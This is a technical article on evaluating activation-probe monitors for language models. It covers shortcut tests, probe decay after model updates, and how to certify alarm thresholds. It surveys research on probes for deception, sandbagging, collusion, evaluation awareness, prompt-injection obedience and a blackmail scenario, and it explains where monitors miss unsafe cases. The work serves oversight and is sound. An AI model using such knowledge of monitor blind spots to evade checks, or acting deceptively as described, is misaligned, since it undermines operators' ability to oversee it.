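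The judge writes its own guidance after reading the steps, but a probe produces only a score, so the guidance used with it has to come from elsewhere. A difference in their results could therefore reflect better detection or better advice.

### Larger studies of looping

Another study makes the idea behind the probe more plausible than this one test does. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 reasoning traces per model and used a text-similarity rule to find where each began to repeat itself. They then trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of each paragraph. On four benchmarks not used to train it, the classifier for a 7-billion-parameter model had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on three and 0.80 on the fourth, a set of competition problems.

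Noticing a loop early is harder. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) used linear classifiers to separate looping from normal reasoning almost perfectly on two models, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. When they used such classifiers to predict loops of repeated statements before the repetition began, they caught 64% to 76% of the loops and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal runs. They tested at least 50 runs of each kind per model and excluded models that looped too rarely to provide that many. The prediction result is more relevant to the Cognitive Companion, which is supposed to step in while the reasoning can still be saved.

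### A repeat that would settle the matter

The researchers acknowledge most of these problems. They call the work a feasibility study, report the undefined AUROC, and list the small dataset, the self-grading and the overlap between training and evaluation tasks as limitations. They plan to collect at least 200 examples of each class and to use an outside judge. At the rates in their two sessions, they would need between 700 and about 2,100 steps to get 200 degraded ones.

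Those 200 examples should come from 200 different tasks, since eight steps from each of 25 tasks would be far less useful. Harder problems would speed up the collection. Duan and colleagues published a set of 700 on which open-weight reasoning models looped between 15% and 62% of the time, and a program can check the answers to many of them, such as route-planning puzzles. Gemma ran at a sampling temperature of 1.0. A lower temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens less random, would also produce more loops. For the 7-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues tested on graduate-level science questions, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of repetitive paragraphs from 73% to 25%. But loops collected at a low temperature may differ from those the monitor will meet, so the test runs should use the normal temperature.

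A stronger model should label each run after reading all of it, with separate labels for looping, drifting and being stuck, and people should check a sample. The researchers should then cross-validate by task, using scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* to keep all of a task's steps in one fold, and choose the layer using only the training folds. With 200 independent examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.84 would have an interval of about ±0.04. They should also score the same steps by word overlap, which they already compute. If word overlap ranks loops as well as the probe does, they don't need the hidden states to detect loops.

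After freezing the probe, they could test the interventions on about 100 new tasks with checkable answers, running each task once under four conditions:

- no monitor
- guidance when the probe raises an alarm
- guidance when the judge raises an alarm
- guidance at random moments, as often as the probe gives it

The guidance should be worded the same way in every condition. The random condition is needed because any interruption might help a model that is stuck, and because some models recover unaided. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examines traces in which a model repeated the same faulty derivation two or three more times and then noticed its mistake. If guidance triggered by the probe works no better than randomly timed guidance, the probe's alarms add no benefit.

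The outcomes measured should be correct answers and tokens used, rather than Gemma's assessment of its own reasoning. Xie and colleagues measured both. On one set of 500 maths problems, cutting off repetitive reasoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 90.8% to 83.2%, and letting it continue from a short new prompt brought accuracy back to 89.6%. Measuring only repetition would have missed the drop in accuracy.

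One hundred tasks would be enough to detect an effect as large as the reported +0.47. For an effect of that size, an 80% chance of a significant result takes about 71 independent runs per condition, and the original study had 18. If the true effect is closer to the +0.16 that remains without the Liar Paradox, the same chance would take more than 600.

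## Testing whether the probe detects the state itself

A probe can have an AUROC near 1 on a large, carefully split test set without detecting the unwanted state. If the positive examples also share a topic, a phrase, a prompt format or a typical length, the probe can rely on that feature instead. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to spot malicious banners in a web-browsing agent's screenshots. It had an AUROC of 0.998, but it couldn't distinguish a malicious banner from one filled with gibberish.

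A larger sample from the same source doesn't show whether a probe detects deception or something correlated with it. Suppose 90% of deceptive transcripts and 10% of honest ones contain an instruction to keep a secret. A probe that detects only this instruction ranks a random deceptive transcript above a random honest one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties with probability 0.18. AUROC counts ties as half, so the probe scores 0.90. With 100 times as many transcripts, the confidence interval shrinks around 0.90. If the instruction is equally common in honest and deceptive conversations in live traffic, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

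Developers can look for such shortcuts with four tests, starting with the cheapest.

### A word-count classifier on the same text

The developer counts how often each word or short phrase appears in each text, fits logistic regression to the counts, and tests it on the same split as the probe. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may still detect the state, but the test examples are too easy to show that the hidden states contributed anything. If the probe does clearly better, it uses something beyond vocabulary, although that could still be the topic or the format.

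Probes often do little better than classifiers that only count words. In Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), *False Sense of Security*, probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy, but word-count classifiers exceeded 95% on most of the same datasets. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks from word patterns alone. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, made similar comparisons for three other targets. The first two rows of the table come from *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* and the rest from Gao.

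| What the classifier detects or predicts | AUROC from text | AUROC from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| High-stakes input | 0.940 | 0.945 |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.907 | 0.942 |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.786 | 0.803 |

Hidden states help most with sentiment, because it depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". On the high-stakes inputs, which come from McKenzie and colleagues' data, words alone did almost as well as a probe. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.957, so the hidden states added a little. For the last two rows, Gao strengthened the text classifier with forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The probe still predicted refusals better, but Gao found no reliable gain on the agent task.

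The baseline should also include simple facts about the text, such as its length. Li and colleagues tested probes on malicious instructions hidden in a web page's code or in the output of a tool. The probes had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.77, while a classifier that used only four numbers scored 1. One of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and the clean version of the same step, which is zero for every clean example by construction. That number isn't available in live use, so the classifier is useless as a monitor, but its score shows that the test set leaked the labels.

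*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports every probe's margin over the best of four text classifiers. On Qwen3-1.7B, one probe was 98.2% accurate at recognising questions about events after the model's training data ended. The best text classifier reached 95.2%, since nearly all of those questions name a year. A probe for whether the model would answer correctly was at most 3 points better than the best text classifier. Kazei cautions against drawing conclusions from a margin of a couple of points, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the text score is the best from only four classifiers.

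The margin was much larger for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. It was 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, though only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B. This is plausible because a refusal is the model's own behavior and has to come from its hidden states, while the correctness of an answer depends on facts that the model may not represent.

### Removing the telling text

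Some transcripts contain a passage that reveals the label, such as an instruction to deceive or a statement of the model's plan. The developer can delete the passage before running the transcript through the model, then score the rest with the probe. Skipping the passage's tokens only at the scoring step isn't enough, because the hidden states of later tokens depend on earlier ones and can still carry the passage's content.

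If removing a passage barely changes the AUROC, the probe didn't depend on it. If the AUROC falls sharply and the passage was an instruction the developer used to create the examples, the probe had learned a shortcut. If the passage was instead the model's own admission that it was cheating, the probe was using real evidence and can still be valuable. But a judge model could have read the same admission, and the probe may miss a model that cheats without saying so.

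*Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (2025) applied this test to sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation), sycophancy and bias. Removing the textual evidence lowered the AUROC by 10 to 30 points, depending on the setting. A drop of that size would reduce an AUROC of 0.90 to between 0.60 and 0.80.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a much larger change for probes that detect malicious requests. When the most telling words were removed, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models. A probe with no signal would score 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe scored the harmless request above the malicious one in more than 90% of pairs, so the hidden states still separated the two groups, although the paper treats the result as a collapse. The deletions themselves may have made the malicious requests distinguishable, for example by making them shorter or less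 grammatical. Deleting a similar share of words from the harmless requests would help to rule this out.

### Leaving out whole scenarios

Keeping all steps of a run on the same side of the split stops a probe from scoring well by recognising individual runs. A stricter test holds out every example from one scenario, dataset or method of generating data. If the AUROC stays high, the probe has learned something that isn't specific to its training scenarios, though it could still be a cue that all the scenarios share, such as the same instruction to deceive. If the AUROC falls, the probe has partly learned to recognise scenarios, or the training data covered too few forms of the unwanted state.

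A small experiment on collusion between agents used 100 prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B to collude and 100 honest counterparts. Across nine layers, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.66 with ordinary cross-validation and between 0.55 and 0.63 with whole scenarios held out. The average fell by 0.03, which could easily be noise, since each held-out scenario contained four prompts. The probe was weak either way, even though a word-count classifier clearly separated the two kinds of prompt from their wording. The labels recorded which instruction the model had received, and nobody checked whether it would actually have colluded.

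Wang and colleagues found a far bigger drop. They trained probes on one set of harmful prompts and tested them on others. The probes caught at most 31% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and in several cases almost none. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B did no better than one on the 8-billion-parameter version. These results use a fixed threshold, so they may understate how well the probes ranked the new prompts, but an operator who kept the old threshold would still have missed most of them.

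Other probes have transferred well. Goldowsky-Dill's team trained probes on simple instructed lies that also detected several kinds of strategic deception, and the high-stakes probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic text worked on mostly human-written conversations. Kazei tested probes for answer correctness across three sets of factual questions without refitting them. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, but transfer collapsed on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

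The Llama probe was also unusually strong. On one question set, it beat the text classifiers by 25 points, while the probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B beat them by 4 and 6. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei points to Llama's training, in which Meta taught the model to refuse questions that it tended to get wrong. Whatever the cause, a probe that transfers on one model may fail on another, so developers need to repeat the test for each model they monitor.

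### Matched cases that differ only in the state

The most demanding test uses pairs of examples that differ only in the unwanted state. If the probe still ranks the positives higher, it is probably not relying on shortcuts. If its AUROC falls to about 0.5, it was relying on something the two examples share. It is hard to make pairs that differ in only this respect.

Li and colleagues placed three harmless banners at the same spot in the same screenshots as the malicious one, matching its colour and, where they had text, its font. They then checked how well their probe ranked the malicious banner above each harmless one.

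| Harmless banner | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish with the same number of characters | 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.65 |
| A harmless instruction of similar length | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.87 |
| A coloured rectangle without text | 0.99 | 0.97 to 1.00 |

The probe had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it, which is unsurprising because the clean screenshots in its training data had no banner. With only 20 test runs, the intervals are wide, and given the 0.72, the probe may also be somewhat sensitive to what the text said.

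Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, for instance by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. Their probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded them, the false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%, so the probes had been relying heavily on how the requests were phrased. But the harmless training examples came from general collections of instructions and questions, so training gave the probes little evidence that a request phrased this way could be harmless.

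The natural remedy is to put matched cases in the training data. Bajwa and Poesio used sycophancy data in which 29% of the negative examples show the assistant agreeing with a user who is right. A probe that detects only agreement gets these wrong. *The Illusion of Intent* trained probes on pairs of malicious and harmless requests with the same vocabulary. In a pilot study, these probes did much better on such pairs than ordinary probes did.

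Some probes are more accurate than text-based classifiers when the wording misleads. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognise what a request requires of a model, such as where the information comes from and whether the task affects the outside world. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three of its labels right 94% of the time, against 83% for a classifier using word counts. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, accuracy fell to 60% for the probe and 39% for word counts, which widened the probe's lead from 11 to 21 percentage points.

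### Does a model know that it is being tested?

Matched cases are especially important for "evaluation awareness", where a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts and generalised to different prompts of each kind. But test prompts usually look like benchmark questions, and deployment prompts like ordinary chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied the format separately from the context and found that probes trained in the usual way mostly tracked the format.

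Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, August 2026) built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. They then ran 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer showed awareness of being tested. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well.

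The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge found no sign of awareness in 94% to 99.8% of answers, depending on the model. With so few positives, even a probe that ranked every prompt perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.4 for the model that showed awareness most often, and about 0.07 for the one that showed it least. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The comparison with random directions is more convincing, and it is a good reason not to use this direction to decide whether a model recognised a particular test.

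### Predicting a harmful action

A monitor that recognises a dangerous situation is useful, but operators also want to know whether the model is about to do something harmful. Fomin, David and LeVi presented three negative results on this question in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper.

A direction separated a fine-tuned version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from the original with an AUROC of 1, but it did not predict what the model was about to do. Its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model then continued unsafe text.

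Probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified prompts by topic with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting the model's future behaviour reached 0.80, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Using a probe trained on one topic for another gave no benefit in five of six cases.

The third test used directions for emotion concepts in Gemma-3-27B and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. Two versions of the scenario with the same beginning produced indistinguishable hidden states until the texts diverged, because the same model computes the same hidden states from the same text. A probe therefore can't predict an action before the event that triggers it has happened.

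Two papers also report positive results. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* compared ways of predicting from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be unsafe. A linear probe did significantly better than every method that used only the text, including judgments by people and by highly capable language models. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting, three steps ahead, that a Qwen2.5-7B agent would fail at a simulated household task. The probes may have relied partly on how far the run had progressed, but the AUROC was still at least 0.939 after all linear information about the step number was removed. The probes also generalized to types of task that were not in the training data.

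These results are compatible with those of Fomin and colleagues. Half-finished reasoning often contains signs of its conclusion, and an agent that will fail three steps later may already have gone wrong. Predicting a choice before the model has started working on it is much harder.

### Can hidden states contain more than the text?

Probes are sometimes said to reveal what a model knows but doesn't write. There is a simple argument against taking this too literally. A model with fixed weights computes its hidden states from the text it has received and written so far. Someone with the whole text and a copy of the model could therefore recompute every hidden state. If Y is the label, O the text and A the hidden states, this means that

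I(Y; A | O) = 0

Once we know the text, the hidden states contain no further information about the label. Gao points out that any rule based on hidden states can be rewritten as a rule based on text, which runs the model on the text and applies the original rule to the resulting hidden states. An ideal reader of the text would therefore do at least as well as any probe. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reaches a compatible result. It bounds the advantage of a monitor that sees activations as well as text by an amount that depends on the extra information in the activations. If there is none, an ideal monitor gains nothing from them.

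The argument applies only if the reader has all of the text. A judge that sees the answer but not the system prompt lacks information that the hidden states may contain.

The ideal reader also has unlimited computing power and can, in effect, simulate the monitored model. Real classifiers have limited data and time. Suppose an agent reports that 50 expenses add up to $4,310. The text contains enough information to check the total, but a classifier that uses only word counts couldn't do so. If the model has added up the expenses itself, a weighted sum of its hidden state might be enough to detect a wrong total.

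*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) makes this distinction for models that generate human movement. It uses the term "usable information" for what a given kind of classifier can extract. Processing can increase usable information, as in Alain and Bengio's example of the lion. The savings in labelled data can be large, as in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiments.

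A probe's lead over a text classifier is therefore evidence that the probe extracts the information with less compute or from fewer examples, not that the information can't be found in the text. For an operator, the practical comparison is between the probe and the best judge model they can afford to run.

### Decay after a model update

Even if a probe passes all four tests, people can still deliberately evade it, and it can stop working when the operator changes the model.

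Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models in 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes. Some updates used quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. The tests covered six layers and five random subsets of the training data, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

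| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

The comparisons are far from independent, since they involve only two models and a handful of fine-tuned versions. The exact percentages could easily change with other models, but the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appeared in both models.

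The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the comparisons for personal information showed a fall of at least 0.05, against 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for a probe that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may be why the personal-information probe was damaged most.

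AUROC can understate the damage. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

The information usually survived in a slightly different form, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a way to repair the old probes without labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map that converts the new hidden states into the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result. Of 216 probes, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC, which is a lenient threshold, but the probes for personal information returned to about 0.86, as good as before the update.

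The repair requires a copy of the old model, so operators should keep one. They should also keep a labelled test set and rerun the probe on it after every fine-tuning, because a stale probe still produces scores, with no sign that anything is wrong.

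## Setting an alarm threshold

An operator has to choose one threshold, usually one that flags very few harmless conversations. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a probe with a good AUROC can still miss most harmful ones at the chosen threshold. In a test published in October 2026, one probe on an AI agent had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases when its threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate.

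### Two probes with an AUROC of 0.90

Suppose probe A scores 80% of positives above every negative but can't distinguish the other 20% from negatives. Its AUROC, the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative, is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Probe B gives every positive a high score, but 20% of negatives, such as harmless questions about computer security, score just as high. Its AUROC is also 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

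| False positive rate | Positives that A catches | Positives that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

To cut B's false positive rate to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until only one in 20 of the high-scoring negatives exceeds it, and then only one in 20 positives exceeds it too. B would be a very poor choice for blocking users, but it would be a better first stage for a cascade than A because it catches every positive at a false positive rate of 20%.

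Real monitors can also rank differently by AUROC than at a fixed false positive rate. The best probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained had a higher mean AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but the prompted model caught more high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%.

Training a probe for the highest AUROC can therefore be the wrong goal. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, optimizing it only for false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and produced fewer false positives. The method is still unproven, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version aimed at a 5% false positive rate caught only 57% of refusals instead of 72%.

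### What counts as one false alarm

A probe can score every token, but whoever handles a false alarm has to review a whole conversation or agent run. The developer should therefore first decide which of these units to use when counting false alarms.

Suppose a monitor checks a healthy run n times, and each check has a probability p of raising a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in the run is

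1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a run is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-check run, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

Checks within a run are rarely independent, so the false alarm rate per check doesn't determine the rate per run. With ten checks per run and a 5% false alarm rate at each check, the share of runs with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 5%, if the same runs trigger a false alarm at every check, to 50%, if no run triggers more than one.

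The solution is to give each run a single score, the highest it reaches at any check, and to set the threshold using those scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts a safe output as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold. The highest score already reflects how the checks in a run depend on each other, so the developer doesn't have to model that dependence. But the negative runs need to be about as long as those in live use, because a longer run has more chances to reach a high score.

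### When most alarms are false

The next decision is how many false alarms to allow, and this depends on how rare the unwanted state is. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is high-stakes, and the operator uses the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues, which catches 43% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are high-stakes and the probe catches 43. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 99,900, or 999. Only 43 of the 1,042 alarms are true, which is about 4%. In general,

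share of alarms that are true = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

where π is the share of conversations that contain the unwanted state. In the data that McKenzie and colleagues used for testing, π was 0.5, so about 98% of the same probe's alarms would have been true.

When positives are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are true. The best judge from the same study catches 55% of positives, which raises that share from 4% to 5%, and a monitor that caught every positive would reach only 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 43% would raise the share to 30%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.04%.

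This problem is familiar from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even if the detection software flagged all 20, it would have to flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. With 100 false alarms a day and two real intrusions, about 2% of alarms would be true, and Axelsson expected that people would stop responding to them. Axelsson did not measure this, but it fits an old piece of security lore mentioned in the paper, that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

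### How many negatives a threshold needs

An operator who wants false alarms on at most 5% of runs can score negatives that were not used in training and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it, but the true rate will then be over 5% about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way for 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 negatives. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate within the limit, and choosing them by cross-validation was no better.

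A threshold with a safety margin avoids this. Let α be the budget, and let t be the score that exactly a fraction α of all negatives exceed. The developer scores m independent negatives and uses the highest of their scores as the threshold. This threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below t, which requires all m negatives to score below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the probability that all of them do is (1 − α)^m. For this to be at most δ, the developer needs

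m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, the developer can be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate is within the budget.

| False alarm budget | Independent negatives needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Tong and colleagues give 45 for the 10% budget, but that is the number for a 5% budget at 90% confidence. The negatives have to be independent at the level of the chosen unit, so 59 steps from three agent runs are far too few.

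These minimum numbers give a very cautious threshold. On average, only one new negative in 60 will exceed the highest of 59 scores. That is about a third of the 5% allowed, so the operator misses positives that a lower threshold would catch. With more negatives, the developer can use the r-th highest score instead of the highest, where r is the largest value for which the probability that fewer than r of the m negatives exceed t is at most δ. The table shows r for the numbers of negatives in Gao's four tests.

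| Independent negatives | Threshold for a 5% budget | Threshold for a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | None | None |
| 69 | Highest score | 3rd highest |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 5th highest |
| 372 | 12th highest | 28th highest |

Schirmer and colleagues compare this guarantee with a weaker one, which keeps the false alarm rate within the budget only on average over many possible sets of negatives. The weaker guarantee needs only 19 negatives for a 5% budget and allows a lower threshold, so the monitor catches more positives. But an operator has only one set of negatives, and its scores may happen to be low, which would make the threshold too low. If the threshold is the highest of 19 scores, the probability that the true false alarm rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%.

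### What a certified threshold doesn't guarantee

The calculation uses no positive examples, so it doesn't measure how many positives the monitor catches. A monitor that outputs random numbers can have a certified false alarm rate of 5%, but it will catch only about 5% of positives.

Monitors set to the same false alarm rate can differ widely in how many errors they catch. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small Mistral model as it solved maths problems, with thresholds set to allow false alarms on 30% of correct solutions. A monitor based on a separate model trained to check reasoning steps caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while one based on the Mistral model's own token probabilities caught about half.

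The guarantee also assumes that the negatives in live use resemble those used to set the threshold. In the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, the moving-average probe at a fixed threshold had a false positive rate about 13 times as high on very long prompts as on ordinary short ones. Bajwa and Poesio report AUROCs instead of accuracy partly because a threshold that suits data like the training set may not suit new data. AUROC is reasonable for comparing probes, but an operator still needs a threshold.

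The last step is to freeze the threshold and run the monitor once on a test set that contains both positives and negatives and is chosen to resemble live use. If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, the next test needs new data. The number of positives determines how precisely the test measures the true positive rate. For example, if a monitor catches none of 38 independent positives, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0% to 9%.

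### Gao's four tests

Gao applied a procedure like this to four monitoring problems. For each, one monitor used only text and information derived from it, and a combined monitor also used a probe on hidden states. The AUROCs in the table are for the combined monitors, and the other columns show the share of positives caught with thresholds certified at 95% confidence.

| What the monitor detects or predicts | AUROC | 5% budget, text only | 5% budget, combined | 10% budget, text only | 10% budget, combined |
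|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 0.957 | 38% | 64% | 67% | 74% |
| Whether the model will refuse a new request | 0.943 | 62% | 71% | 74% | 77% |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.799 | 5% | 3% | 58% | 58% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two tests, hidden states clearly improved detection at the 5% budget, by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs (95% interval 15 to 43) and 8 points for refusals (5 to 12). At the 10% budget, the gain for refusals was about 3 points, and the gain for high-stakes inputs could have been due to chance. The AUROCs barely reflected the gains at the 5% budget. For high-stakes inputs, the combined monitor's AUROC was only 0.017 higher than the text monitor's.

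Neither monitor caught 80% of positives, the minimum Gao had set for both budgets. Gao chose that figure for the project, and some operators would accept less. The result for high-stakes inputs also reflects a shortage of negatives. There were only 69, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them, and the combined monitor raised false alarms on just 0.7% of test negatives. A larger set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and better detection.

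The AUROC of 0.92 came from the third test, in which an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing an instruction planted by an attacker. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and scored the results by case rather than by attempt. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 cases, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts.

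A secondary probe, which averaged hidden states over the whole request, ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. But at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% setting it caught four. The AUROC is for attempts and the detection rate is for cases, so they are not directly comparable, but the results show how a few high-scoring safe cases can make an alarm miss unsafe ones. The threshold was the second-highest score among the 100 safe cases used for calibration, so two safe cases that outscore every unsafe one are enough to reduce detection to zero, and they barely affect the AUROC.

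The probe caught none of the 38 positive cases in this test. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40, so the paper labels the evidence insufficient. Even if the test had included two more and the probe had caught both, its detection rate would have been only 5%.

The thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate also exceeded it. The text monitor and the combined monitor each raised false alarms on 15 of 75 negative cases (20%), and the main probe on 14. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the two sets of tasks must have differed. False-alarm rates also varied between applications. At the 5% setting, the text monitor raised false alarms on only 2 of the 75 negative cases (2.7%), but both were in tasks that used the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%.

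When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case, the text monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 5% over ten attempts. The 36% is very uncertain because that comparison included only 14 unsafe cases. Still, a detection rate measured over ten attempts can't be applied to an agent that tries each task once.

In the fourth test, Gao's procedure set no threshold because the calibration data had only 23 independent negatives, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% budget. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms on the 2,237 scored steps in the test data, so its false alarm rate was zero.

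### Logging, review or interruption

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. If the monitor only adds an entry to a log, it doesn't prevent anything, but a false positive rate of several per cent does little harm. People can use the log to see whether a problem is becoming more common after a model update, and they can label a sample of the entries to improve the probe.

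Many false alarms are also acceptable when an alarm only sends the conversation to a judge model, because each one uses only some computation. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that their probes' detection rate at 1% false positives is too low for a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users. They see the probes as possible first filters at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, where the probes catch far more. It makes sense to set the threshold for such a filter using positives. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the first stage of their earlier cascade, choosing a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

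The probe in Anthropic's later system could flag 5.5% of live traffic because the second stage cleared more than 99% of those conversations. Refusing all 5.5% would have been unworkable, since an earlier version of the safeguards refused only 0.38% of traffic and the researchers say that this limited its practical use.

Staff time limits how many alarms people can review. At five minutes each, the 999 false alarms in the example with 100,000 conversations would take 83 hours to check. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, checking them would take about eight hours. If the service handles 100,000 conversations a day, that would fill one person's working day.

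An operator can set several thresholds on one probe, such as a low one for logging and a higher one for blocking. If the operator certifies three thresholds separately at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one exceeds its budget could be as high as 15%. For 95% confidence in all three together, the operator needs to certify each at about 98.3%, which raises the minimum number of negatives for a 1% budget from 299 to 408.

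The false alarm rate must be lowest when an alarm interrupts the model, because each false alarm then deprives the user of an answer or stops an agent halfway through a task. Pausing the run while a judge checks the alarm does less damage than ending the run. The alarm must also come early enough to be useful, which neither AUROC nor the detection rate measures.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, measured detection and timing for a monitor that reads the text record of an agent's steps. With false alarms nominally limited to 10% per run, it caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods caught between 81% and 100% on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms typically came just before the run ended. The older methods could be adequate for deciding which finished runs to inspect, but they would be nearly useless for stopping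 a run before it does damage.

Interrupting an agent may not help, even when the alarm is early and accurate. Gao cites a study of a monitor that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94 but could lower the agents' success rate when it triggered interventions. An operator who plans to interrupt agents should therefore also compare how many tasks the agents complete with and without interruptions.
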